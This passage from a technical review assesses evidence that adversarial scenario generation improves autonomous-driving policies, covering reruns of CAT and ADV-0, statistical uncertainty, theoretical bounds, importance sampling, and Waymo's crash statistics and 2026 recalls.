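Averaging over benchmarks hides such differences, and, as KE:SAI points out, it makes a policy's rank depend on which tests the average includes. The averages in ADV-0's cross-test give recorded traffic a weight of one fifth and generated attacks four fifths, although attacks like these are rare on the road. KE:SAI is exploring item response theory as an alternative. This statistical method, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the probability that policy i passes scene j is

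$$P_{ij}=\sigma(a_i-d_j)$$

where a_i is the policy's ability, d_j is the scene's difficulty and σ is the logistic function. The formula also shows why anchor scenes matter when the tests change with the policy. If two policies have no scenes in common, adding the same amount to one policy's ability and to the difficulty of all its scenes leaves every probability unchanged. The results then can't distinguish a better policy from one that faced easier attacks.

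## Whether the training helps in recorded traffic the policy has not seen

Training on generated attacks is useful only if it also reduces crashes in traffic that the generator did not alter. Researchers have tested this mainly on held-out WOMD recordings. In these tests, policies trained on attacks usually crash less often than policies trained on recordings alone, but the improvement is smaller than under attack, and most of the tests use about 100 scenes.

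### CAT's original test

Zhang and colleagues trained policies in four ways, always on the same 400 scenes and with the same learning algorithm, TD3:

- on the unaltered recordings only;
- against attacks from the hand-written rule;
- on fixed attacks, which the program chose before training to hit the path the human driver had taken;
- with CAT, which adapts each attack to the policy.

Every policy then drove through 100 other scenes, once with the recorded traffic and once with new CAT attacks:

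| Training | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Route completion, recorded traffic | Crash rate, under attack | Route completion, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 19.89% | 72.91% | 43.33% | 63.48% |
| Hand-written rule | 15.61% | 62.42% | 30.31% | 56.68% |
| Fixed attacks | 17.15% | 68.89% | 36.96% | 63.48% |
| CAT | 13.43% | 72.47% | 28.15% | 67.62% |

In recorded traffic, CAT cut the crash rate by about a third and left route completion almost unchanged. The rule also reduced crashes, but policies trained with it completed 10 percentage points less of their route, and a car that drives less has fewer chances to crash. Dividing the crash rate by route completion gives roughly the number of crashes per full route: 0.273 for training on recordings, 0.250 for the rule, 0.249 for fixed attacks and 0.185 for CAT. By this measure, the rule reduces crashes by 8% instead of 22%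 compared with training on recordings, while CAT's reduction stays at 32%.

Training on fixed attacks lowered the crash rate in recorded traffic by 2.7 points, and adapting the attacks to the policy, as CAT does, lowered it by another 3.7. But because CAT's attacks kept changing, its policies also trained on more varied traffic. The comparison therefore can't show whether the extra benefit came from targeting the policy's weaknesses or from the added variety. One row of the table may contain a copying error, since two training methods have exactly the same route completion under attack, including the published margin.

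Zhang and colleagues show four scenes in which a policy drives better after CAT training. It keeps its distance from a car turning left across its path, overtakes a car that slows down, yields to a cut-in, and passes an oncoming car safely. These responses would be useful in any traffic, but four selected scenes are weak evidence of how the policy usually drives.

All of these policies drove badly by human standards. A hundred nine-second scenes are 15 minutes of driving, so even CAT's policies crashed about once a minute. The researchers chose scenes with complex interactions, and log replay may have added some crashes, but the test still measures how much adversarial training helps a policy that drives poorly. A policy that already handles ordinary traffic well has fewer basic errors to correct, and might gain less or need different attacks.

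### Two reruns with smaller gains

*From Attacks to Curricula* and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* both ran CAT again as a baseline for their own methods, AlignADV and ADV-0. The crash rates in recorded traffic were:

| Experiment | Learning algorithm | Recordings only | CAT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT's original test | TD3 | 19.9% | 13.4% | 6.5 points |
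| Rerun for AlignADV | TD3 | 18.7% | 16.0% | 2.7 points |
| Rerun for ADV-0 | Average of six | 20.9% | 18.3% | 2.6 points |
| Rerun for ADV-0 | TD3 only | 21.0% | 16.0% | 5.0 points |

CAT's reduction in crashes under attack was also smaller in the reruns, at 4.5 points in AlignADV and 5.5 in ADV-0, compared with 15.2 in the original test. The ADV-0 figure is the average against CAT's own attacks. Route completion in recorded traffic rose slightly with CAT in both reruns, so these smaller gains did not come with slower progress.

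The choice of learning algorithm explains part of the difference. In the ADV-0 rerun, CAT reduced crashes in recorded traffic by 5.0 points with TD3 and by 4.0 points with both SAC and a version of SAC that limits safety violations, all of which are off-policy algorithms. CAT helped less with on-policy algorithms, reducing crashes by 2.5 points with a version of PPO that has a similar safety limit and by 1.8 points with ordinary PPO. With GRPO, which scores each drive against others from the same starting point, policies trained with CAT crashed 1.7 points more often than those trained on recordings.

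Forgetting may explain this pattern. An off-policy algorithm stores old drives, which keeps earlier attacks and ordinary traffic in its training data. In the parking experiments by Nolle and colleagues, SAC lost its earlier skills more slowly than PPO. Off-policy algorithms may also learn more from the same number of steps. The ADV-0 study did not test either explanation.

The AlignADV rerun also used TD3, so the choice of algorithm cannot explain its smaller gain. It split the scenes slightly differently, with 382 for training and 98 for testing, and may also have trained for a different number of steps. Both later studies trained for one million steps, while the settings in the CAT paper list "10E6", which could mean one million or ten million.

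The ADV-0 rerun changed more of the set-up. It gave the policy 30 laser beams instead of 72, raised the penalty for a crash from 1 to 10, and added rewards for speed and for reaching the destination.

How carefully each team tuned CAT probably also affected the results. The original paper introduced CAT, and the other two compared their own methods against it. Researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method, which can make the original result too high and the reruns too low.

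The reruns are also not fully independent, because the two papers share two authors, Wei Ma and Jian Sun, and use the same simulator and path predictor. The test scenes probably overlap too, since Stoler and colleagues describe a set of 500 interactive WOMD scenes that earlier studies had used. If the original 100 test scenes happened to suit CAT, the scenes in the reruns may have suited it as well.

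The hand-written rule lost most of its benefit in the ADV-0 rerun. In recorded traffic, policies trained with the rule crashed almost as often as those trained on recordings and covered one percentage point less of their route.

### How much 100 scenes can show

Suppose two policies drive through separate random samples of n scenes and crash in shares p₁ and p₂ of them. The standard error of the difference is

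$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the difference between crash rates of 19.9% and 13.4% on 100 scenes is 5.2 points. CAT's original gain of 6.5 points is therefore only 1.2 standard errors, and the gains of about 2.6 points in the reruns are half a standard error. Two equally good policies would often differ by these amounts by chance. The original drop of 15.2 points under attack is 2.3 standard errors, but in that test each policy faced its own attacks.

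The margins published with these results are much smaller, often 1 to 3 points. In the ADV-0 study, they are standard deviations across training runs that differ only in their random seed, so they leave out the error from the choice of test scenes. Zhang and colleagues do not explain their margins, but 0.88 points for CAT's crash rate is too small to include that error. Averaging over several runs reduces the error from randomness in training but not the error from the choice of these 100 scenes, so 5.2 points is somewhat too high for averaged results.

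A better analysis would use the fact that both policies drove through the same scenes. Only scenes in which one policy crashes and the other does not affect the difference. If b is the share of scenes in which only the policy trained on recordings crashes, and c the share in which only CAT's policy does, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The result depends on how many crashes the policies share. For 20 crashes against 13 in 100 scenes:

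| Scenes in which both crash | Only the recordings policy | Only CAT's policy | Standard error of the 7-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 13 | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 3.5 points |
| 13 | 7 | 0 | 2.6 points |

The improvement would be fairly convincing if CAT's policy crashed only in scenes where the other policy also crashed. If instead both policies crashed in ten scenes, only the other policy crashed in another ten, and only CAT's crashed in three, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 about 9% of the time. The three papers report averages rather than results for each scene, so readers cannot make this calculation.

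An unpaired test would need about 1,900 scenes for a difference of 2.6 points to reach two standard errors. WOMD has more than enough recordings for this, and testing a finished policy takes much less computation than training it.

CAT reduced crashes in all three experiments, and with five of the six algorithms in the ADV-0 rerun. A modest benefit in recorded traffic is therefore more likely than none. Its size is very uncertain, and the one-third reduction originally reported is probably an overestimate.

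### ADV-0 in ordinary recorded traffic

Training with ADV-0's evolving generator instead of on recordings lowered the crash rate in recorded traffic by five percentage points on average and raised route completion from 69.2% to 74.2%. The reduction in crash rate varied by algorithm, from 0.3 points with GRPO to 8.7 with SAC.

The results with TD3 show that a policy can improve against attacks without improving in recorded traffic. Across the five kinds of test traffic, TD3 gained more from retraining the generator than any other algorithm did. Under ADV-0's attacks, retraining lowered the TD3 policies' crash rate from 42.3% to 32.3%. In recorded traffic, however, their crash rate rose from 16.0%, which was also CAT's rate, to 18.7%. That increase is small enough to be chance. The policies may also have accepted slightly more risk in exchange for progress, since they covered 2.6 percentage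 points more of their route than those trained with the fixed generator.

### Dangerous scenes from real recordings

Ordinary recordings contain few situations that test emergency skills, so the ADV-0 researchers searched 500 further WOMD scenes for rare or dangerous ones. They used four criteria:

- The time to collision falls below 0.4 seconds.
- One vehicle crosses a spot less than a second after another has left it.
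- A vehicle brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared or changes its acceleration very abruptly.
- The vehicles' movements belong to one of the two rarest of ten groups, which a clustering algorithm formed from the shapes and speeds of their paths.

The policies drove through each selected scene with replayed traffic and again with reactive traffic, in which the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model and a simple rule for changing lanes. A near miss was a drive without a collision in which the time to collision fell below one second or the gap below half a metre. The averages in reactive traffic were:

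| Training | Near misses | Time when only very hard braking would avoid a crash | Average shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0, evolving generator | 63.5% | 33.7% | 0.99 s |
| CAT | 83.0% | 44.8% | 0.83 s |
| Hand-written rule | 74.5% | 48.8% | 0.86 s |
| Recordings only | 89.5% | 69.7% | 0.59 s |

ADV-0's policies also drove more smoothly. In replayed traffic, the methods ranked in the same order by near-miss rate, from 61.0% for ADV-0 to 85.1% for training on recordings.

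The near-miss rate is hard to interpret because it leaves out collisions, and the paper gives no crash rates for these scenes. A policy with 80 near misses and 5 crashes in 100 drives is much safer than one with 60 near misses and 30 crashes, but it has the higher near-miss rate. CAT's policies might have more near misses than the rule's because they turned some crashes into near misses. The other measures make it unlikely that ADV-0's near-miss rate is low because of frequent crashes. A policy that crashed often would have a short average time to collision, and ADV-0's was the longest.

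The sample is small here too. The percentages in the paper imply 16 to 37 scenes per criterion, and the overall averages weight each criterion equally. If the four groups of scenes do not overlap, the 19.6-point difference between ADV-0 and CAT has a standard error of roughly 6 points. This is stronger statistical evidence than the crash rates in ordinary recorded traffic, but it concerns near misses rather than crashes.

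Stoler and colleagues object that researchers often test a policy only on attacks from the method used to train it. They trained policies on 400 WOMD scenes with CAT's training schedule but with attacks from their own generator, SEAL. They then tested the policies on attacks from several generators and on unaltered recordings that an earlier method, SafeShift, had identified as relevant to safety. They report that SEAL raised task success by more than 20% over earlier methods, both in generated traffic and in the unaltered recordings. This supports the idea that training against more realistic, reactive attackers produces better policies. Because the main comparison is with other adversarial methods, it is weaker evidence that training on attacks is better than ordinary training.

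The ADV-0 and SEAL tests both avoid generated behaviour but still share much with training. The scenes come from the same dataset and therefore the same six US cities. The simulator is also the same, and it gives the policy exact distances and speeds, which a real car would have to estimate from its sensors. The other vehicles either replay a recording or follow a formula, so they do not show how a person would react to the policy's driving. Good results on these scenes show that the training carries over to new encounters within this simulated setting.

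### ADV-0's lower bound on real-world return

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also gives a mathematical argument that training against the generator helps in real traffic. Its theorem compares the policy's expected return in real traffic, J_real, with its expected return against the generator, J_adv:

$$J_{\text{real}}\;\ge\;J_{\text{adv}}-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}$$

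Here γ is the discount factor, V_max is the highest return the policy could expect from any state, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generator and the original traffic predictor. The idea is that if generated and real traffic are similar, a policy that does well against the generator must also do fairly well in real traffic.

In the proof, the difference in return is a sum over time steps, where each term is the difference in the expected value of the next state. Each term is at most 2V_max times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two kinds of traffic. Adding up the terms gives the factor 1/(1 − γ), and the total variation distance is itself at most √(D/2).

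The experiments use γ = 0.99, and typical returns are 40 to 50. With V_max = 50 and D = 0.1, the subtracted term is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\times0.99\times50}{0.01}\times\sqrt{0.1}\;\approx\;2{,}200$$

A policy that earns 45 against the generator is therefore guaranteed a return of at least about −2,170 in real traffic, which is too low to be useful because no drive in the simulator could go that badly. Reducing the subtracted term to 10 points would require a D of about 0.000002, which means a generator almost identical to the original predictor.

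Setting V_max to 50 understates the subtracted term. The appendix defines V_max as the largest reward in a single step divided by 1 − γ. The bonus of 10 for reaching the destination therefore makes V_max at least 1,000, which raises the subtracted term to about 44,000.

A companion theorem bounds the expected safety cost in the same way. If each collision adds 1 to that cost and D = 0.1, the bound allows the cost to be about 4,400 higher in real traffic than against the generator, even though a drive ends at its first collision and so can have at most one.

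Much of the looseness comes from counting the mismatch again at every time step, although the generator chooses the other car's path only once per scene. Treating the whole path as a single random choice gives a much tighter bound:

$$J_{\text{real}}\;\ge\;J_{\text{adv}}-R\,\sqrt{D/2}$$

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible returns. With R = 60, the subtracted term is 13 points at D = 0.1. At D = 0.27, the figure the researchers report after two million steps, it is 22 points. With returns around 45, this would be a weak guarantee but a meaningful one.

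Both bounds depend on an assumption stated in the paper's appendix. The proof replaces real traffic with the original predictor's traffic, on the grounds that the predictor learned from a large collection of recordings and closely approximates reality. This assumption may be reasonable for common manoeuvres, but it is weakest for the rare and dangerous ones that are the reason for adversarial training. The researchers call the related requirement that real events stay within the predictor's range "a strong assumption".

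The theorem would give no reason to attack the policy even if the predictor matched real traffic. The subtracted term is zero when the generator is identical to the predictor, so the best guarantee would come from training in the predictor's ordinary traffic. If the predictor does not match real traffic, the bound needs another term for the difference, which nobody can measure for events missing from the recordings. The policy might still learn more per drive from attacks than from ordinary traffic, but the theorem does not cover learning speed, so the case for adversarial training rests on the experiments.

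### Variety and scale as a rival explanation

The policies trained on recordings may do badly partly because they train on so little traffic. One million steps at ten steps per second is about 28 hours of driving, or at least 11,000 nine-second drives, so each of the 400 recorded scenes comes up about 28 times. A policy can memorize the particular cars in those recordings instead of learning to drive, and any method that varies the traffic would make memorizing harder.

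ADV-0 provides some evidence that the training helps in recorded traffic the policy has not seen. The gap between a policy's performance on training and test scenes narrowed when the generator kept evolving. According to the paper, discovering varied failures reduces overfitting to limited data. Training on more recordings, without any attacks, might have the same effect.

A direct test of whether attacks help would replace each attack with a random plausible path from the same predictor. Policies trained with and without attacks would then train in equally varied traffic, but only the first group would face traffic aimed at its weaknesses. The closest published result is ADV-0's temperature experiment, in which the policies did worse at τ = 5 than at τ = 0.1. However, even τ = 5 may have strongly favoured attacks. If the program used raw returns, a path that lowered the policy's return by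 20 points would have been about 55 times as likely as a harmless one.

Another comparison would give the control group more recordings. Koprulu and colleagues, for example, trained on 80,000 WOMD scenes without any attackers. CAT, ADV-0 and AlignADV all trained their control policies on the same 400 or so scenes as their other policies. Their results show that attacks help when recordings are scarce, but a company with a fleet of test vehicles has plenty of recordings.

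Before CAT, *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2022) examined how the design and number of simulated scenarios affect what a driving policy learns. It also found that many popular reinforcement learning algorithms did poorly because they planned too little and took extremely long to train. The differences between algorithms in the ADV-0 rerun suggest that a weak learning algorithm could make any change in the traffic look more or less important than it is.

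The strongest evidence that scale helps comes from self-play, in which copies of the learning policy control all the vehicles. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any recordings of human drivers. The policy beat the previous best results in tests on recorded traffic. The simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. Charraut and colleagues later released OpenGigaflow, which follows the same approach.

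In self-play, dangerous encounters arise without rewarding any vehicle for making another crash, because half-trained drivers cut in, brake late and misjudge gaps. Self-play therefore shows that a policy can become robust without a dedicated attacker. But the traffic in self-play also changes with every update, so the method does not show that adapting the traffic to the policy is unnecessary. As the policy improves, so do the drivers around it, and the encounters change from crude errors to closer negotiations over space.

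The two approaches also use very different amounts of driving experience. One million training steps amount to about 28 hours of driving, or 1,400 kilometres at an average of 50 km/h. The self-play policy had roughly a million times as much, and Gigaflow produces 28 hours of experience in less than a third of a second. This difference in experience could outweigh any advantage of well-chosen attacks, so the results can't show which method would do better with the same resources.

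Even the adversarial studies do not compare methods at equal compute. Each method gets the same number of training steps, but generating attacks takes extra time. In the time one run took with ADV-0's evolving generator, CAT could have completed nearly half a million more steps. The ADV-0 study reports no running time for training on recordings alone, which needs no generator and should be faster still.

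The AlignADV rerun suggests that training on attacks helps when the number of training steps is fixed. Policies trained with CAT needed about 950,000 steps to bring their crash rate in recorded traffic below 16%, and policies trained on recordings did not do so within the limit of one million. More steps alone might not have closed the gap, because there were only 382 scenes to learn from. A fair test would give both methods the same computing time and let the control group use it to train on new recordings. None of the studies of CAT, SEAL, AlignADV or ADV-0 reports such a test.

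## From simulation results to crash rates on public roads

An adversarial generator can put an attack into every training drive, but a car on a public road may travel thousands of kilometres between aggressive cut-ins. The crash rate per kilometre on public roads therefore depends on both how often each kind of encounter occurs and how well the policy handles it.

### Fewer crashes under attack, more on the road

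Let f_i be the number of encounters of kind i in a million kilometres, and c_i the probability that the policy crashes in one of them. The crash rate per million kilometres is

$$R=\sum_i f_i\,c_i$$

In an invented example, a car meets 100 aggressive cut-ins and a million ordinary interactions, such as following another car, in every million kilometres. Adversarial training halves the policy's crash probability in cut-ins but triples it in ordinary interactions:

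| Encounter | Number per million km | Crash probability before | Crashes before | Crash probability after | Crashes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive cut-in | 100 | 2% | 2 | 1% | 1 |
| Ordinary interaction | 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 | 3 in a million | 3 |
| Total | | | 3 | | 4 |

The crash rate falls by 50% in a test that contains only cut-ins, but it rises by a third on the road because the crash risk per ordinary interaction goes from one in a million to two in a million. Ordinary interactions are so common that this small increase outweighs the improvement on cut-ins.

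Forgetting could cause such a rise, and researchers would struggle to notice it. If the crash rate were three per million ordinary interactions, they would have to simulate about a million interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one crash. CAT and ADV-0 lowered crash rates in recorded traffic, which suggests that practice against attacks also helps elsewhere. But those policies still crashed in more than a tenth of the test scenes, so the results provide little evidence about risks of one in a million.

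The frequencies can change too, because other drivers respond to the way the policy drives. Suppose the retrained policy leaves larger gaps, and other drivers cut in 250 times per million kilometres instead of 100. If 1% of cut-ins lead to a crash, they cause 2.5 crashes per million kilometres, more than the 2 before training, although the policy handles each cut-in better. A fixed set of test scenarios cannot show this effect, because the researcher decides in advance how many cut-ins it contains.

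### Weighting test results by natural frequency

Importance sampling is a statistical method that corrects for the unnatural mix of scenarios in an adversarial test. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in natural traffic, q(x) its probability in the test, and C(x) the probability that the policy crashes in it. The crash probability in natural traffic is then

$$\sum_x p(x)\,C(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(x)$$

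The right-hand side is an average over the test scenarios, with each crash weighted by p(x)/q(x). If a scenario is a thousand times more common in the test than on public roads, each crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Before its adversarial training, the policy from the example crashes in about 100 of the 5,000 cut-ins in a test of 10,000 encounters. Cut-ins make up half of the test but only about one in 10,000 natural encounters, so each cut-in crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weighted average is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or two crashes per million encounters, which agrees with the table. In natural traffic, the policy would need about 50 million encounters to produce 100 cut-in crashes.

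For a complete drive, the weight is a product over the time steps:

$$w=\prod_k\frac{p(b_k\mid s_k)}{q(b_k\mid s_k)}$$

where b_k is what the other vehicles do at step k and s_k is the state of the traffic. Products of this length can vary enormously. Over 90 steps, a ratio of 0.9 at every step gives a weight below 0.0001, and a ratio of 1.1 gives one above 5,000. A handful of drives with huge weights would then determine the whole estimate.

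Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, dealt with this problem by making background vehicles attack only at critical moments. These vehicles drive naturally most of the time, so nearly all the factors in the product equal 1. A learned attacker takes over when a manoeuvre could lead to a crash, and its training leaves out all the uneventful moments. The method sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, so a crash rate that would take 100 million kilometres of natural simulated driving to measure would need between 1,000 and 100,000 kilometres. The estimate is also unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated tests is the true rate under the traffic model.

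### When the weights give the wrong answer

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in almost every test. Suppose the researcher repeats the test of 10,000 encounters on the retrained policy from the example. The estimated crash rate from cut-ins is about one per million kilometres, which is correct. But at three crashes per million interactions, the 5,000 ordinary interactions have only a 1.5% chance of including a crash. In the other 98.5% of tests, the estimated total is about one crash per million kilometres, when the true rate is four. A single ordinary crash would add 200 crashes per million kilometres to the estimate. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but a developer usually runs only one. The error arises because the test concentrates on cut-ins, the old policy's main weakness, while most of the new policy's crashes happen in ordinary interactions.

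The weights also require the natural frequencies. If aggressive cut-ins actually occur 300 times per million kilometres, an estimate that assumes 100 is too low by a factor of three, and more simulation will not correct it. The frequencies of rare events are the least certain. WOMD's 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds amount to about 556 hours, or 22,000 kilometres at an average of 40 km/h. Even if the scenes were a random sample of driving, an event that appears in none of them could happen up to about 135 times per million kilometres, at 95% confidence.

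Weighting cannot correct for events that the generator never produces. Where q(x) is zero, the test contains no crashes to weight, so the estimate omits that part of the risk with no sign of the gap. CAT has this problem even for ordinary cut-ins, because it gives every path except the top-scoring one a probability of zero. ADV-0 chooses randomly among candidate paths with known probabilities, so researchers could in principle calculate weights for them. Neither method alters the road, so both give a closed lane or a flooded street a probability of zero unless the recording already contains one.

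### Tests on physical vehicles

A simulated crash rate also depends on how well the simulator represents the vehicle. A real car brakes with a delay, and its sensors can misjudge distances. Feng and colleagues tested their attackers on highway and urban test tracks, where a real automated car drove among simulated vehicles that its software treated as real. This form of augmented reality lets researchers stage a crash without damaging anything. It tests the car's decisions and physical response, but not how well its sensors would detect the attacking cars, which exist only in software. Feng and colleagues also evaluated an existing driving system without training it on the attacks.

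Zhong Cao and colleagues came closer to testing an improvement loop on a physical vehicle. Their 2023 method trains a policy on data collected while driving, and uses it in place of a default policy only where there is enough evidence that it will do at least as well. They evaluated the method in simulation and on an experimental vehicle. The fallback to a default policy resembles R2SE's switching. But the training data came from the car's own driving, not from a generator designed to find failures, so the test is only indirect evidence for adversarial training.

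The experiments with CAT, SEAL, SAGE, AlignADV and ADV-0 all took place in simulators. Even a successful track test of an adversarially trained policy would cover too little distance to establish a crash rate.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated in 2016 how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety by mileage alone. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. If a car's true fatality rate per mile is λ, the probability of driving m miles without one is

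$$e^{-\lambda m}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than the human one, this probability must be at most 5% when λ equals the human rate:

$$m=\frac{\ln 20}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one fatality occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% would require data from roughly 96 fatalities, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

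Less severe crashes are more frequent, so measuring their rate takes less driving. Waymo uses a human benchmark of 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so 14 million miles without such a crash would support the same kind of statement. This evidence concerns injuries, so a developer has to assume that deaths follow the same pattern.

### What old mileage is worth after an update

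The calculation assumes that the driver stays the same throughout. A policy in an adversarial loop changes with every update, so strictly speaking the count of miles starts again each time. Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million driverless miles in February, and its online safety data list 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 15 million miles a month, a new software version would need a year and a half to reach 275 million miles, and the company would have replaced it long before then.

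Discarding all the old miles is too strict if an update changes little. A developer can run the old and new versions through the same recorded drives to find where their actions differ. If they differ in 1% of miles, the old record remains good evidence about the other 99%, as long as the changed actions do not lead the car into different situations later. But the changed miles can contain most of the danger. One fatality per million of those miles would add one per 100 million miles overall, which is almost the entire human rate.

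Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes 3 million affected miles without a fatality. In normal service only one mile in a hundred is affected, so the fleet would have to drive 300 million miles, no fewer than a completely new driver would need. Simulations or track tests that contain only the affected situations would need 3 million. The old mileage is therefore most useful when combined with targeted tests, and the quality of those tests is limited by the quality of the developer's list of affected situations.

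Road data can reveal a large increase in crashes sooner than a small one. Waymo's cars have 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or about ten a month at the present mileage. A doubling of that rate would probably stand out within a month or two, while a 20% rise would take about a year to distinguish from chance.

### Waymo's simulator and crash record

Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, publishes more about its safety than most developers, but it has not published a test of adversarial training on its road fleet. Its crash record therefore shows how safely its cars drive but not what any one training method contributed.

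In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and lidar data (distance measurements from laser scanners). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, so that the model could draw on a large collection of videos as well as Waymo's own driving. Engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, giving the car different driving commands, or altering the road layout and the behaviour of other road users. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with the sensor data a Waymo car would have recorded.

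The demonstrations include a vehicle driving the wrong way, a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo published no benchmark results with them, such as how often its driver fails in the generated scenes or how closely simulated failures match real ones. It also did not explain how it uses the scenes to train its driver. Importance sampling would be of little use for many of these scenes, because nobody knows how often a robotaxi would encounter them on real roads.

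Waymo's crash data are much more detailed. They cover only driverless trips and include a comparison with human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The 95% reduction implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. An estimate based on so few crashes is uncertain, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, would be 85% below the benchmark.

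Waymo also divides the crashes by type, using a method that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, applied to the first 56.7 million miles. The main groups among crashes with a reported injury are:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
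| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

In this table, rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human total. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which a human driver ran into a Waymo car. If Waymo eliminated every remaining injury crash between vehicles at intersections, its total would fall by 8%, but a 17% rise in rear-end crashes would offset that reduction. A policy that brakes more readily to avoid a crossing car could easily cause some of these additional rear-end crashes.

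Several choices affect the comparison. The human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways. Waymo adjusts it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but cannot adjust it for the time of day. It raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, but does not adjust the rate for serious injuries in this way. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that the car is safer than an attentive human. The count includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo braked suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other, that crash would not be counted.

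An outside assessment by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, also found fewer crashes, though its estimate was less favourable. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and keeping only crashes serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have reported them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction for crashes with injuries was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

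The IIHS results varied widely by city, with 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Waymo's figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it counts only crashes with injuries, covers a longer period, and uses the benchmark adjusted for the areas where its cars drive.

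IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily publishes its mileage. US companies must report crashes to the federal regulator, but not the distance they drive. IIHS concluded that the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor driverless cars continuously as fleets grow. Without mileage for each software version, outsiders also cannot tell whether an update made a fleet safer.

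### Failures without a hostile driver

Waymo's recalls in 2026 concerned situations that can arise without anyone driving dangerously. A recall of driverless cars usually means a software update or new limits on where the cars may go. The company describes the defect in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and concerns flooded roads. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car had recognised the hazard, so the fault was in its decision to continue. The same day, Waymo restricted its cars at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA required an amended report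 describing that remedy.

The June recall concerned closed construction zones on freeways and covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. Cars drove past signs for closed ramps in six events in Phoenix in April, and between cones into lanes with active construction in seven events in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second possibility resembles the exposure example, because an effort to reduce one risk would have increased another. The filing does not explain how the software came to have those priorities, so it provides no evidence about adversarial training.

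A generator that only changes the paths of other cars to cause collisions would not find failures such as entering a closed lane. A world model can produce scenes with closed lanes, but a search for these failures would also need a score that counts entering the lane as a failure even when no crash follows. The crash rate does not include them either, because a car that drives through an empty construction zone without crashing adds to the miles driven but not to the crash count.

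The 13 events also show a weakness in the mileage calculation, which assumes that failures occur independently. Twelve of the events happened on two days. All the cars run much the same software, so a construction site layout that causes one car to fail can cause every other car that passes to fail too. The fleet may therefore drive millions of miles without an incident only because it has not yet encountered such a layout.

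### When the update does not fix the problem

Waymo began installing its construction-zone fix on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. In November, Waymo cars entered construction zones again. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three drove into a closed section of US Route 101, and that another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway driving elsewhere.

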